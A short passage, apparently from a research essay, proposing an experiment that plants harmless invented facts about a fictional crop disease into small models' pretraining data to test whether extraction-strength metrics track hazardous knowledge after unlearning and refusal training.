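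A better test could still use invented facts, for the control they provide, but change how the models learn them. Researchers could write harmless documents about a fictional crop disease and mix them into the pretraining text of small models. Some models would train on one wording of each fact, others on hundreds of wordings with links to related facts, and a matching group on nothing about the disease. If extraction strength still outperformed the other metrics as the number of wordings grew, the TOFU result would be a better guide to hazardous knowledge. The same models could then go through unlearning and refusal training, so that the faithfulness test would include models that contain the facts but don't output them.
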